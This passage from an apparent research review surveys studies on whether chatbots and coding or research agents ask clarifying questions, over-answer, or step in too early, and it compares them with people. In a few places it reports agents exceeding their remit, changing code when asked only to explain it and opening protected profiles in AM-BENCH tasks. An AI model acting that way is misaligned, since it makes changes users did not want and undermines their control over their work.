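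Shaikh and colleagues used a forecaster to decide when to give Llama 3.1 8B an extra instruction. When the forecaster predicted a correction or a need for clarification, they told the model to ask a clarifying question. When it predicted a follow-up, they told the model to answer and then ask a follow-up question. The model's score rose from about 24% to 54%, well above every unaided model but only four points above what indiscriminate questioning would achieve.

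A short instruction is evidently enough to make even a small model ask, so the low ask rates aren't due to an inability to write questions. It is less clear whether the questions came at the right moments. The forecasters that triggered the instructions were trained in the same way as those that selected the test requests, and the selection had removed requests that a forecaster got wrong. On ordinary traffic, a forecaster with a score of 0.61 would often trigger a needless question or miss a necessary one. No users answered the questions, so the test can't show whether asking led to better replies.

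Some of the labels in RIFTS are also doubtful. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing a clarifying question, but a short list of common causes answers it well. The label comes from a forecast that the user will seek clarification, which people do for many reasons. If they don't know a medical term, for example, a plainer answer would help them more than a question would. "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction" is labeled the same way. Its category covers both severely underspecified requests and requests that need something the models lacked, such as current information. This request is clear enough, but the model had no access to current football news. Other cases are convincing, such as a block of code with no instruction.

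*Generation Space Size* (2025) has already reused these labels as the correct answers when testing methods for detecting ambiguous prompts. A method that classified the tailbone question as clear would be scored as wrong on that question.

### How people phrase requests for advice

If assistants ask questions when they need to, they should ask more often after vague requests than after precise ones. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, examined 16,447 conversations that open with a request for advice, such as which laptop to buy. They grouped the requests by phrasing and had a Claude model record whether the assistant's first reply asked the user a question.

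The study appeared in August 2026, but its figures describe models from several years because it uses the replies in the original logs. Nearly half of the replies come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection from a site where people compared chatbots. Most of the rest come from a larger release of WildChat, and about 9% come from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses chats from that WildChat release that date from as late as July 2025, and it dates ShareChat from April 2023 to October 2025.

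The assistant asked a question in about 8% of replies across all the groups. The rate was 6.7% for a group with average phrasing and still only 11.9% for short, vague requests that mentioned the user's own situation. These rates are higher than the 2% in Shaikh and colleagues' study, but they cover only advice and only first replies, where most of the uncertainty lies. The measure is also broader, because the Claude model was given each reply without the request and asked to list questions "asked back", so it may have counted some closing offers.

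A further group of requests was long but contained little that an adviser could use. Assistants asked questions in 8.1% of these cases, a rate that Baek and colleagues could not distinguish from the average group's after controlling for topic, model, source and length. Only 19% of the replies gave a direct answer, compared with 67% in the average group. Baek and colleagues conclude that assistants respond more to how missing information is presented than to how much is missing. A user who writes "not really sure what I need" practically invites a question, while the same lack of information is easy to miss in a long account of someone's circumstances. Some of these users may not have wanted advice, since the group included only 3% of the requests about personal decisions but 40% of those in a miscellaneous category. However, direct answers were still less common than in the average group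 within every topic and among requests that contained a question mark.

Replies to short, vague requests averaged 240 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2.7 recommendations, compared with 309 tokens and 4.0 recommendations for the average group. Detailed requests got the longest replies, at 369 tokens. If assistants over-responded in order to cover several readings of a request, vague requests should have gotten longer replies with more options. The figures are raw averages, and a long reply to a detailed request may contain nothing superfluous. But they suggest that assistants often give vague answers to vague requests, without covering the possibilities or narrowing them down.

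*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) compared 322 emotional support conversations with older models, some of them from WildChat, to 50 between people. The models relied heavily on advice and information and asked fewer questions than the human supporters. The requests again differed between the two groups, but the roles were more similar here because both the models and the people were trying to support someone.

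### Agents that pause to ask

A coding agent has more reason than a chatbot to check before acting. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf, so a wrong guess can result in unwanted changes to a project instead of just unwanted text.

Some agents do ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Both findings suggest that its questions are somewhat related to real uncertainty. Anthropic warns, however, that the agent may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the results. Claude itself classified the data, and the most common reason it gave for the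 agent's stops was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues call surprisingly low given Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 46% of prompts, by correcting or rejecting the work or reporting that it had failed. The two samples differ, since early adopters who publish their work are unlike the average customer, and the two teams may also have counted different things as a request for clarification.

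The 46% isn't the share of turns in which a question would have helped, because much of software development is trying something, finding that it doesn't work and saying so. A model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about an agent. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes, and 44% of those misreadings followed an underspecified request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with links between them, and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. These percentages imply about 1,900 episodes in which an agent guessed wrong about an underspecified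 request and the developer objected, or roughly nine per hundred sessions. The figure is approximate because causes were among the hardest things to label, and GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time.

In another 10% of episodes, the agent did more than the developer had asked. Some agents changed code when asked only to explain it, and others added infrastructure to a small task. This is the closest equivalent to over-response in an agent's work, though in 39% of these episodes the agent had also misread the developer's intent. Developers took over the work more often after this kind of failure than after any other. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove.

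The most common complaint, at 38%, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction, sometimes an instruction to stop asking for confirmation. The same logs therefore contain both wrong guesses and over-asking, which means asking when the request was already complete. Overall, complaints per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models may explain this, but so may a shift towards command-line agents, which drew fewer complaints per turn. The counts also miss developers who delete extra code without complaining.

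## People and models compared in similar roles

Chat logs can't show how a person would have answered the same request, because the human and AI assistants in them had different jobs. Other researchers have given people and models the same or nearly the same job, which makes it easier to tell whether models say too much, choose the wrong things to say, or speak too soon.

### When to step in

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a teacher watching a student work on brain teasers. The student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose written reasoning the researchers had recorded beforehand. The teacher knew the solution and saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. The teacher could keep reading or, at any point, send the student one message, which ended the task. Twenty-five people each took six puzzles from a set of 30. Four models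 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2) each did the whole set three times.

Teo and colleagues measured how often and how early people and models stepped in when acting as teachers. Models stepped in on 94% of attempts, on average after seeing 24% of the student's reasoning. People stepped in on 74% of attempts, on average after seeing 74% of the reasoning.

Another 25 people and the same four models then did the task. This time they saw the whole attempt, the student's answer and whether it was right before deciding whether they would have stepped in and where.

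| | People, partial view | Models, partial view | People, full view | Models, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |
| Average point of stepping in (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Messages that gave a near-complete solution | 30% | 45% | 14% | 51% |

With the full view, most of the difference in timing disappeared, and models stepped in slightly less often than people. The student got 24 of the 30 puzzles wrong, and based on the totals, people and models both stepped in on about 89% of those attempts. The difference came from the six puzzles the student got right, where models never stepped in but people did 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the answer or to point out a faulty step that hadn't affected it.

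The models can evidently hold back when they know how an attempt will end. With the partial view, they could have waited and sent the message later, but they usually sent it near the beginning, while people in the same position kept reading. The partial-view result is more relevant here because an assistant in a chat always has the partial view.

GPT-5.2 was just as quick to help a more capable student. The student in the puzzle task needed help with four puzzles in five, which could justify stepping in often. In a set of maths problems, the student could solve 70% alone, yet GPT-5.2 stepped in on 95% of those. Gemini 3 Flash did so on only 13%, so the averages hide large differences between models. No people took part in the maths task.

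The procedure may have exaggerated the gap between people and models. A model had to answer yes or no after every 50 characters, roughly two dozen times on a typical puzzle, while people pressed one key to read on and another to step in. A model with only a 5% chance of saying yes each time would have stepped in on about 70% of attempts. The instructions also differed. People were told to help students solve the problems, whereas models were told to teach them to do so "effectively and efficiently", and the word "efficiently" may have encouraged haste. Neither difference explains the behavior of GPT-5.2, which almost always stepped in after the first 50 characters. In a further test on faulty computer code, it did the same when told "Only intervene if truly necessary". When Teo and colleagues showed it 300 characters at a time, it stepped in after the first 300.

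In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), models were also significantly more inclined than people to decide that a facilitator should intervene in an online discussion. Seven of the human participants were very cautious about intervening and three were somewhat cautious. In 36 cases, no person agreed with the verdict of most of the models. The models agreed most strongly on five of these cases, all from discussions where people were telling personal stories, with no argument that might escalate.

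### What to give away

The full view changed when the models stepped in but had little effect on what they wrote. Across both conditions, about 48% of the models' messages gave the student a near-complete solution, compared with about 22% of people's. Including messages that gave the whole solution, the bare answer or the key idea raises the models' share to 96% in each condition, and people's to 68% with the partial view and 45% with the full view. People's other messages mostly ruled out a wrong path, corrected a small error, gave a general hint or confirmed that the student was on the right track.

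In one puzzle, the word BEETROOT changes step by step into YOURSELF, and the solution is "Be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 intervened after 50 characters, when the student had only begun to restate the puzzle. It explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. A person who had read the student's long, fruitless analysis of the letters suggested saying the phrase out loud, which conveyed the same idea but left the student something to work out.

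People had to type their messages, which favours short ones. But typing effort can't explain why they held back the solution. The solution was on their screens throughout, and "Be true to yourself" takes less typing than most hints.

GPT-5.2 sorted all the messages into categories and was also one of the teachers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The models had been told to teach, so a near-complete solution counts as a fault in this experiment. It might not be a fault when someone just wants a broken program fixed and isn't trying to learn.

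People also give more information than they are asked for, as when participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' 2023 experiments offered iced coffee in place of iced tea. The teachers in Teo and colleagues' study, by contrast, gave less information than they could have. In both cases, what people said seems to have depended on the other person's goal, which was to get a cold drink in the first study and to learn to solve puzzles in the second.

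GPT-3, the model in those experiments, came out in 2020, so its results are weak evidence about current models. The human results are less dated, and they show why counting additions isn't enough, since a count would treat offering an iced coffee the same as reciting the menu.

### How much to say

Models also tend to use more words than people in the same position. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared 199 turns by human project managers in meetings with replies that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave at the same points. The managers' turns averaged 23.5 words and the model's averaged 38.5. The role and the preceding conversation were the same for both, but the comparison covers only one old model.

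The gap was much wider in telephone conversation. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (*Cognitive Science*, 2025), Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter compared 200 transcripts of real calls with model-generated calls matched on topic and on the speakers' gender, age and education. In the main part of the call, people averaged 14 words per turn. GPT-4 averaged 53 to 56, depending on its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 78 to 84. Even when saying goodbye, these models used 29 to 56 words per turn, while people used about five.

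The models also reached the topic sooner. The real callers took about 12 turns, whereas GPT-4 took between four and eight and Claude about six.

Two other models came much closer to human length, Vicuna with 17 words per turn and Wayfarer with 19. They wrote each call in a single request, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request, so the difference in length could come from either the model or the method. Assistants also write one turn at a time in a chat. In all these transcripts, a model wrote both sides, so no listener could cut a turn short.

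The callers weren't there to answer requests, so long turns in a telephone call are not necessarily over-responses. Human turns are also not always adequate. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a model scored human conversations at 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. Unclear intent, straying off topic and answering too little were relatively common. A model that matched the length of human turns could therefore also pick up these faults.

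Some findings about long replies involve no people. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had GPT-4.1 play seven people who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. Four models advised them, and a fifth rated the 28 conversations. The advisers wrote 1.8 to 3.3 words for every word from the simulated person, and their turns averaged about 280 to 590 words.

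Fonseca and colleagues had no human baseline, so their study can't show that models talk more than human advisers would. They judged the models against clinical guidance, which recommends listening and calming the person before offering solutions. By that standard the replies seem too long, because people in acute distress can take in little at once. The rater also found that every model sometimes offered solutions before exploring the situation. This happened about once per conversation or less for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and more than four times for Mistral Medium.

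The simulated help-seekers are another problem. The reported averages imply that they wrote roughly 150 to 190 words at a time, which is a lot for someone in shock. A real person might write 30, and we don't know whether the advisers would have shortened their replies to match.

### Talking aloud

Voice assistants take part in speech, where turns are usually short. For *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, a 2026 educational data mining study, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 78 university students of German playing spot-the-difference with pictures of a haunted house. Each student played once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice model. About 60% played with the classmate first.

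The students averaged 66.5 turns of about 12 words with a classmate and 22.2 turns of 18 words with the AI. In total, they said roughly 800 words to a classmate and 400 to the AI, although the conversations with the AI were only a fifth shorter. They spoke for 48% of the time with a classmate and 37% with the AI. Scheinberg and colleagues had told the AI to keep to one or two sentences and had capped the length of its replies, but it still took up more of the conversation than human partners did.

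The 48% is less informative than it looks because both classmates were in the study, and their average share could not exceed half unless they talked over each other. Two learners with the same task and similar German will tend to split the time evenly, whereas a fluent human tutor might well have talked as much as the AI. The classmates also met face to face or on Zoom and looked at pictures, while the AI had only sound and a written description. The study shows that talking to this AI differed from talking to a classmate, but not how much of the difference was due to the partner being a machine.

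The AI's wordiness also had a benefit. Scheinberg and colleagues measured uptake, meaning how often students reused words or grammatical patterns their partner had used first. The AI introduced about 80 words new to the conversation, compared with 36 from a classmate, and students adopted about seven of the AI's words and six of the classmate's. There was no reliable difference in vocabulary uptake once the researchers adjusted for how much each partner said. For grammar, students picked up 5.2 of the last 15 patterns the AI had used, such as the right case after a preposition, compared with 3.2 with a classmate, and this difference remained after a similar adjustment.

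Scheinberg and colleagues suggest that the AI's complete sentences are easier to copy than a classmate's fragments and restarts. They measured reuse within the session, so the result doesn't show that anyone learned the patterns for good. But the students came partly to get more exposure to German, so some of what would be padding elsewhere may have been useful here. Two-thirds of those who answered the survey liked talking to the AI, and their satisfaction did not depend on their share of the talking time.

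*Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) examines 30 recordings of English learners talking with ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking with proficient speakers. All the conversations started from the same scene, in which two classmates meet on a Monday. The proficient speakers' turns ranged from a single word to several sentences. In the extract used to illustrate ChatGPT's turns, every ChatGPT turn had several parts. Waring chose extracts to illustrate patterns and did not count how often those patterns occurred, so the extracts show how the differences arise but not how common they are.

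Models ask plenty of follow-up questions in friendly conversation, so a low ask rate is not a general feature of models. When a learner mentioned preparing for a job interview, ChatGPT called this exciting, remarked that preparation can be intense but rewarding, and asked what the job was, whether the learner felt ready, and whether any parts felt uncertain. A proficient speaker who heard about a trip to the cinema asked which film it was and waited for the answer before asking something else. In Mayor and colleagues' invented telephone calls, all the models asked more questions than the real callers did.

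ChatGPT generally didn't ask questions to check understanding. One learner said that the opera she had seen was "Moby Dick". After three seconds of silence, ChatGPT replied that La Bohème was such a classic. The two names sound nothing alike, so Waring rules out a simple mishearing. Whatever the cause, a person who hadn't caught the name would probably have asked for it again. Another learner asked what "genres" meant and how to spell it, but ChatGPT defined and spelled "thriller" instead. Waring describes this as putting progress ahead of mutual understanding. Even so, learners got much more room to speak than they usually do in a classroom, and they often practised asking for clarification.

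Users can interrupt a voice assistant, unlike one in a chat window, but only crudely. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) report in *Everything Counts* that ChatGPT's voice mode appears to detect the end of a turn from silence alone. It may therefore treat a listener's "uh huh" as a complete turn and stop to answer it, although people use such sounds to tell a speaker to carry on. Scheinberg and colleagues' system treated a fifth of a second of silence as the end of a turn. Their students paused less within turns when talking to the AI, which may reflect greater fluency, but the system may also have ended some students' turns when they paused.

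Rudaz and colleagues had no human comparison group, but in one of their recordings a friend and the assistant answer the same question. Cédric, a beginner, asks ChatGPT how to play a card game. It tells him that every player receives a certain number of cards, then moves on to the winning combinations. He asks "how many" while it is talking and gets no reply. A friend holds up three fingers and silently mouths the number to avoid triggering the assistant. Cédric tells ChatGPT to wait and asks again. It says that players generally start with ten, that they can adjust this as they wish, and that ten is a good number to begin with. When he says his friend prefers three, it tells him three is perfect for a start.

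## Tests of excess length and of asking when information is missing

Studies that put people and models in the same role are slow to run, so each covers only a few models. A benchmark gives every model the same requests and scores the replies against a standard written in advance. It can cover dozens of models, but its results depend heavily on the choice of standard.

### Length beyond the shortest sufficient answer

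*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a short reply. Of these, 126 are questions about a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 are requests for one line of code or one command. The other 60 contain almost no information, such as "help", "42" or a row of smiley faces. The right reply to most of these is a brief request for clarification, though "thanks" needs only an acknowledgment.

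The researchers wrote a baseline for each prompt, the shortest reply they considered correct, clear and sufficient. If a model's reply has *L* characters and the baseline has *B*, the score is max(0, *L* − *B*). For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline is "0", so *B* is 1. One wordy reply gives the temperature on two scales, mentions standard pressure and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point. It has 147 characters and scores 146. "Water freezes at 0 °C." would score 21, though few people would call it wordy. Differences of 20 or 30 points therefore mean little.

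A model's overall score is the average of its median scores in the three groups. The table shows eight of the 76 models, with scores rounded to whole characters.

| Model | Overall | Near-empty prompts | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
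| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333 | 231 | 125 | 644 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest overall score and GLM-4.5 the highest. The median score was about 275 extra characters, or some 45 words. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. Scores can also differ widely between successive versions of one model. GLM-4.6 scored 931 and GLM-4.7 only 66, so whatever made GLM-4.5 so wordy was evidently not hard to change.

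The overall score does not show how results differed between the groups. GPT-5 added almost nothing to single facts but a good deal to near-empty prompts, while GPT-4o added most to one-line code. The near-empty prompts matter most here because they call for a question. Gemini 3 Flash answered "42" with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, Jackie Robinson's shirt number and the computer code for an asterisk before asking whether the user had a question in mind. In its written reasoning about the prompt "1", DeepSeek V3.2 considered asking for clarification but decided against it: "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information". The researchers had used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so the model seems to have supplied that instruction itself.

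A model can also score high on these prompts by asking a long-winded question. A fifth of the models had medians between 130 and 142 characters, and a polite two-sentence request for details could easily be that long.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, so the wrong answer "1" would get a perfect score on a question about the freezing point of water. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, but added that Pluto is larger than Mercury, even though the diameters it gave show the opposite. A user who got only the first sentence would have been better informed, but YapBench counts the mistake only as extra length.

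Borisov and colleagues set the baselines by internal review and revised or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing. The scores therefore measure how far replies exceed the length the researchers considered sufficient, and some users would want a longer answer. Commercial chat apps usually have a system prompt, which may make their replies longer or shorter than those in the test.

### What the extra text contains

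A character count doesn't distinguish useful additions from padding. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of replies by what it contributed. They gave 12 models questions from five collections with reference answers, and the replies were nearly always longer than the references. For questions from Google searches, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 142 tokens, compared with 27 for the reference answers.

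Two of the researchers then marked up 500 replies.

| Content | Share of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | 42% | "Paris", for the capital of France |
| Additional information | 21% | Paris is a centre of art and culture |
| Irrelevant text | 18% | A remark about recipes after a question about Columbus |
| Explanation | 11.5% | The steps in adding 2 and 2 |
| Conversational text | 5% | "I hope that helps!" |
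| Repetition | About 2% (the remainder) | A closing summary |

Additional information is the closest of these to over-response. It made up more than a third of the text beyond the minimal answer, much more than pleasantries did.

The share of irrelevant text in the sample probably doesn't reflect current assistants. Much of the irrelevant text came from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models and from Llama 3.1, which often continued for hundreds of tokens after the answer. The newer models in the sample, including GPT-4o mini, added more information and explanation than the older ones. If that trend has continued, most of the extra text in today's replies is something a reader might want, so it is harder to judge how much to cut.

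In about 19% of replies, the minimal answer did not come first, usually because the reply opened with pleasantries. This weakens the argument that users can skip what they don't need, since they have to find the answer before they can stop reading. Poddar and colleagues used mainly factual questions and left out matters of opinion, for which nobody could say how long a minimal answer should be.

### Real requests with the details removed

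Most real requests contain more information than "42" does. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* introduced VagueBench, a benchmark built from queries that people had sent to a commercial assistant. From more than 100,000 queries, the researchers kept the 4,930 that were clear, self-contained and detailed. Language models listed the information in each query, on average 1.4 goals and 4.6 details, and then rewrote the query without some of it.

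Suppose a user wants a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The intent-vague version leaves the task unclear but keeps the details, as in "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The fully vague version is "Help me work on this article". Intent-vague queries keep 77% of the original information on average, and fully vague ones keep 19%. Because the researchers know what is missing, they can have a simulated user reveal each item when a model asks about it, and count how many items the model recovers.

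The test set contains 250 queries in each form. A language model classifies the first reply as a question or an answer. An answer that ends with an optional question counts as an answer.

| Model | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
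| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions on four of the intent-vague queries and 27 of the fully vague ones, so its asking depended at least a little on how much information was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 22 of the intent-vague queries and 21 of the fully vague ones, which suggests that something else triggered its questions. Qwen3.5-27B asked on 1.6% of complete queries, the same rate as for intent-vague ones, though prompting or retraining makes it ask much more often on vague queries.

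The intent-vague results are weaker evidence of a fault than they look, because many of these queries probably have one reading likely enough to make guessing better than asking. For example, almost anyone who reads "five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" will guess that the user wants a summary. The scores for answer quality also suggest this. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matched the full request, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. The drop from complete queries was more than twice as large when the query lacked both the task and the details as when it lacked only the task.

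Even some fully vague queries have a reasonable direct answer. One such query is "Palo Alto Japanese food", from a simulated user who wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business meal at about $120 a head, preferably with a private room. By the benchmark's standard, a model that replies with five good restaurants has failed to ask. But a person who typed that query into a search engine would expect a list, and could then mention the private room.

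To check that the vague queries called for a question, the researchers had two graduate students judge 100 of them. The students said a question was warranted for at least 96% of the intent-vague queries and all of the fully vague ones. However, they saw the complete query next to the vague one. Someone who already knows about the business meal and the private room will naturally think the assistant should have asked, but the model saw only four words. The students' answers confirm that information was missing, which the researchers knew because they had removed it, but they don't show what a person who saw only the vague query would have done.

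The simulated users also differ from real ones because the researchers started with detailed requests, so every simulated user knows exactly what they want. Real people who type four words may have no budget or occasion in mind, and might answer a question about the budget with "I don't know."

### Whether models recognise ambiguity

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have failed to detect that information was missing, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that the second explanation is often right. They took 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which annotators had marked the ambiguous questions. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate task, classified each one as ambiguous or not.

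GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 recognised 76%. But when answering ambiguous questions, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 0.5% of replies and GPT-4.1 in 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, at 4.9%. A clarifying question counted even if it came after a full answer, which is a looser standard than VagueBench's, so the low rates are not due to a strict definition of asking.

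The claim that the models "know" has weaker support. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 made the opposite error and recognised only 15% of the ambiguous questions. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, falls between 51% and 62% for the ten models, while random guessing would score 50%. A model that acted on such judgments would often interrupt users unnecessarily. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more clarifying questions than the others, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

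The instructions may have contributed to both parts of the result. The prompt for the judging task listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, which may have encouraged the models to find one. For the answering task, Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly, which does little to encourage clarifying questions.

Asking a clarifying question also may not be the best reply to "Who played Annie?" An assistant could name all three actresses, with the years, in one sentence. The analysis would count that reply as an answer without clarification, just as it would count a reply that named one actress and ignored the other films.

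The models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* includes a test of newer models on the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of them and GLM-5 on 0.9%.

When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with the ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification even less often, in 0.3% of cases rather than 2.3%. They suggest that models treat such passages as a sign that a question is answerable, even when it still has several readings. If so, an assistant that searches the web before replying may be especially unlikely to ask what the user meant.

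### Research agents that ask, assume or carry on

A deep research agent searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations, so a wrong guess at the start can waste the whole search.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first looked at what real users left out of their requests. Three junior researchers used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks and reworded their requests when a report missed the point. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first requests, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks.

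They sorted the agents' behavior into three categories. Some agents ask the user a question instead of writing the report. Others assume, which means they point out the gap, state how they will fill it and proceed. The rest are "unaware", meaning that neither their recorded reasoning nor their report shows any sign of the gap. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for questions stripped of every kind of information that could be removed.

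| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 asked a little more often here than on VagueBench's fully vague queries. It asked at most about 2% of the time when a question was missing only its scope or only a preference. DR Tulu's low rate may be partly because it doesn't support multi-turn conversations, so a user would have to submit a new request to answer its question.

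Reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than "unaware" ones in three of four comparisons, but this doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when a good guess can fill it, and comment on it when the uncertainty is greater. In that case, the reports with stated assumptions would be worse because the questions were harder.

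The quality scores also need careful reading, because graders judged every report against the original, complete question. Removing all the details reduced scores by 26% to 65%. One question concerned *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that traps worms, and the reworded version said only "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote about two groups of fungi, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. It could have found out which species the user meant only by asking. The lower score shows that the missing name mattered, but the report may have been a fair answer to the question DR Tulu received. Occasionally, removing details did not lower the score. When another question was reworded to say "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed the original sodium hydroxide and zeolite, and its score went up.

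The share of citations that supported the report's claims did not change significantly when details were missing from the request, so users can't tell from how well a report is sourced whether it is about the right thing.

### Agents that carry out tasks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested agents on 48 tasks such as sorting email, combining sales records and setting folder permissions. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who wrote the puzzle about an animal that can swim.) The five models were two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, so this is the most up-to-date of these tests. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage what it sees.

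Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a restriction is either ambiguous or missing. Over 20,160 runs, how often the agents asked clarifying questions depended strongly on what was unclear.

| What was unclear | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 11.7% | 15.6% |
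| A restriction on what the agent may do | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The best evidence of a real fault is that agents asked a question in fewer than a third of the runs with missing goals. In one task, the complete request tells the agent to count the lines in a file. The version without the goal names the file and lists things the agent must not do, but never says what it should do. It is hard to think of a good reply that isn't a question, yet some agents simply stopped. A closer look at 141 missing-goal runs by GLM-5.3 in one harness found 112 that broke no rules but left the task unfinished. The agent asked a question in 55 of those and asked nothing in the other 57.

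The figure for missing restrictions deserves much less weight. In one task, the complete request is to schedule a meeting without opening protected profiles. The incomplete version omits the ban and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The scoring still applies the ban, so an agent that follows this instruction and opens a protected profile is counted as breaking a rule it never received. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing restrictions, and every completed run broke the unstated rules. An agent can't reasonably ask about a restriction when nothing in the request suggests that one exists, so its developer would do better to block access to the protected files.

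The setting also gave agents little reason to ask. Nobody answered their questions, and at least one harness, Codex, ran in a non-interactive mode. All four harnesses ran the same models, but NullClaw had an ask rate of 26.6% on the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. An ask rate measured in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

To estimate how much asking might have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which a system asked a question and replaced its result with that system's average on the complete version of the task. For tasks with missing goals, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. The estimate assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing, and that the system would then have done as well as if it had known from the start.

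### When a question is due

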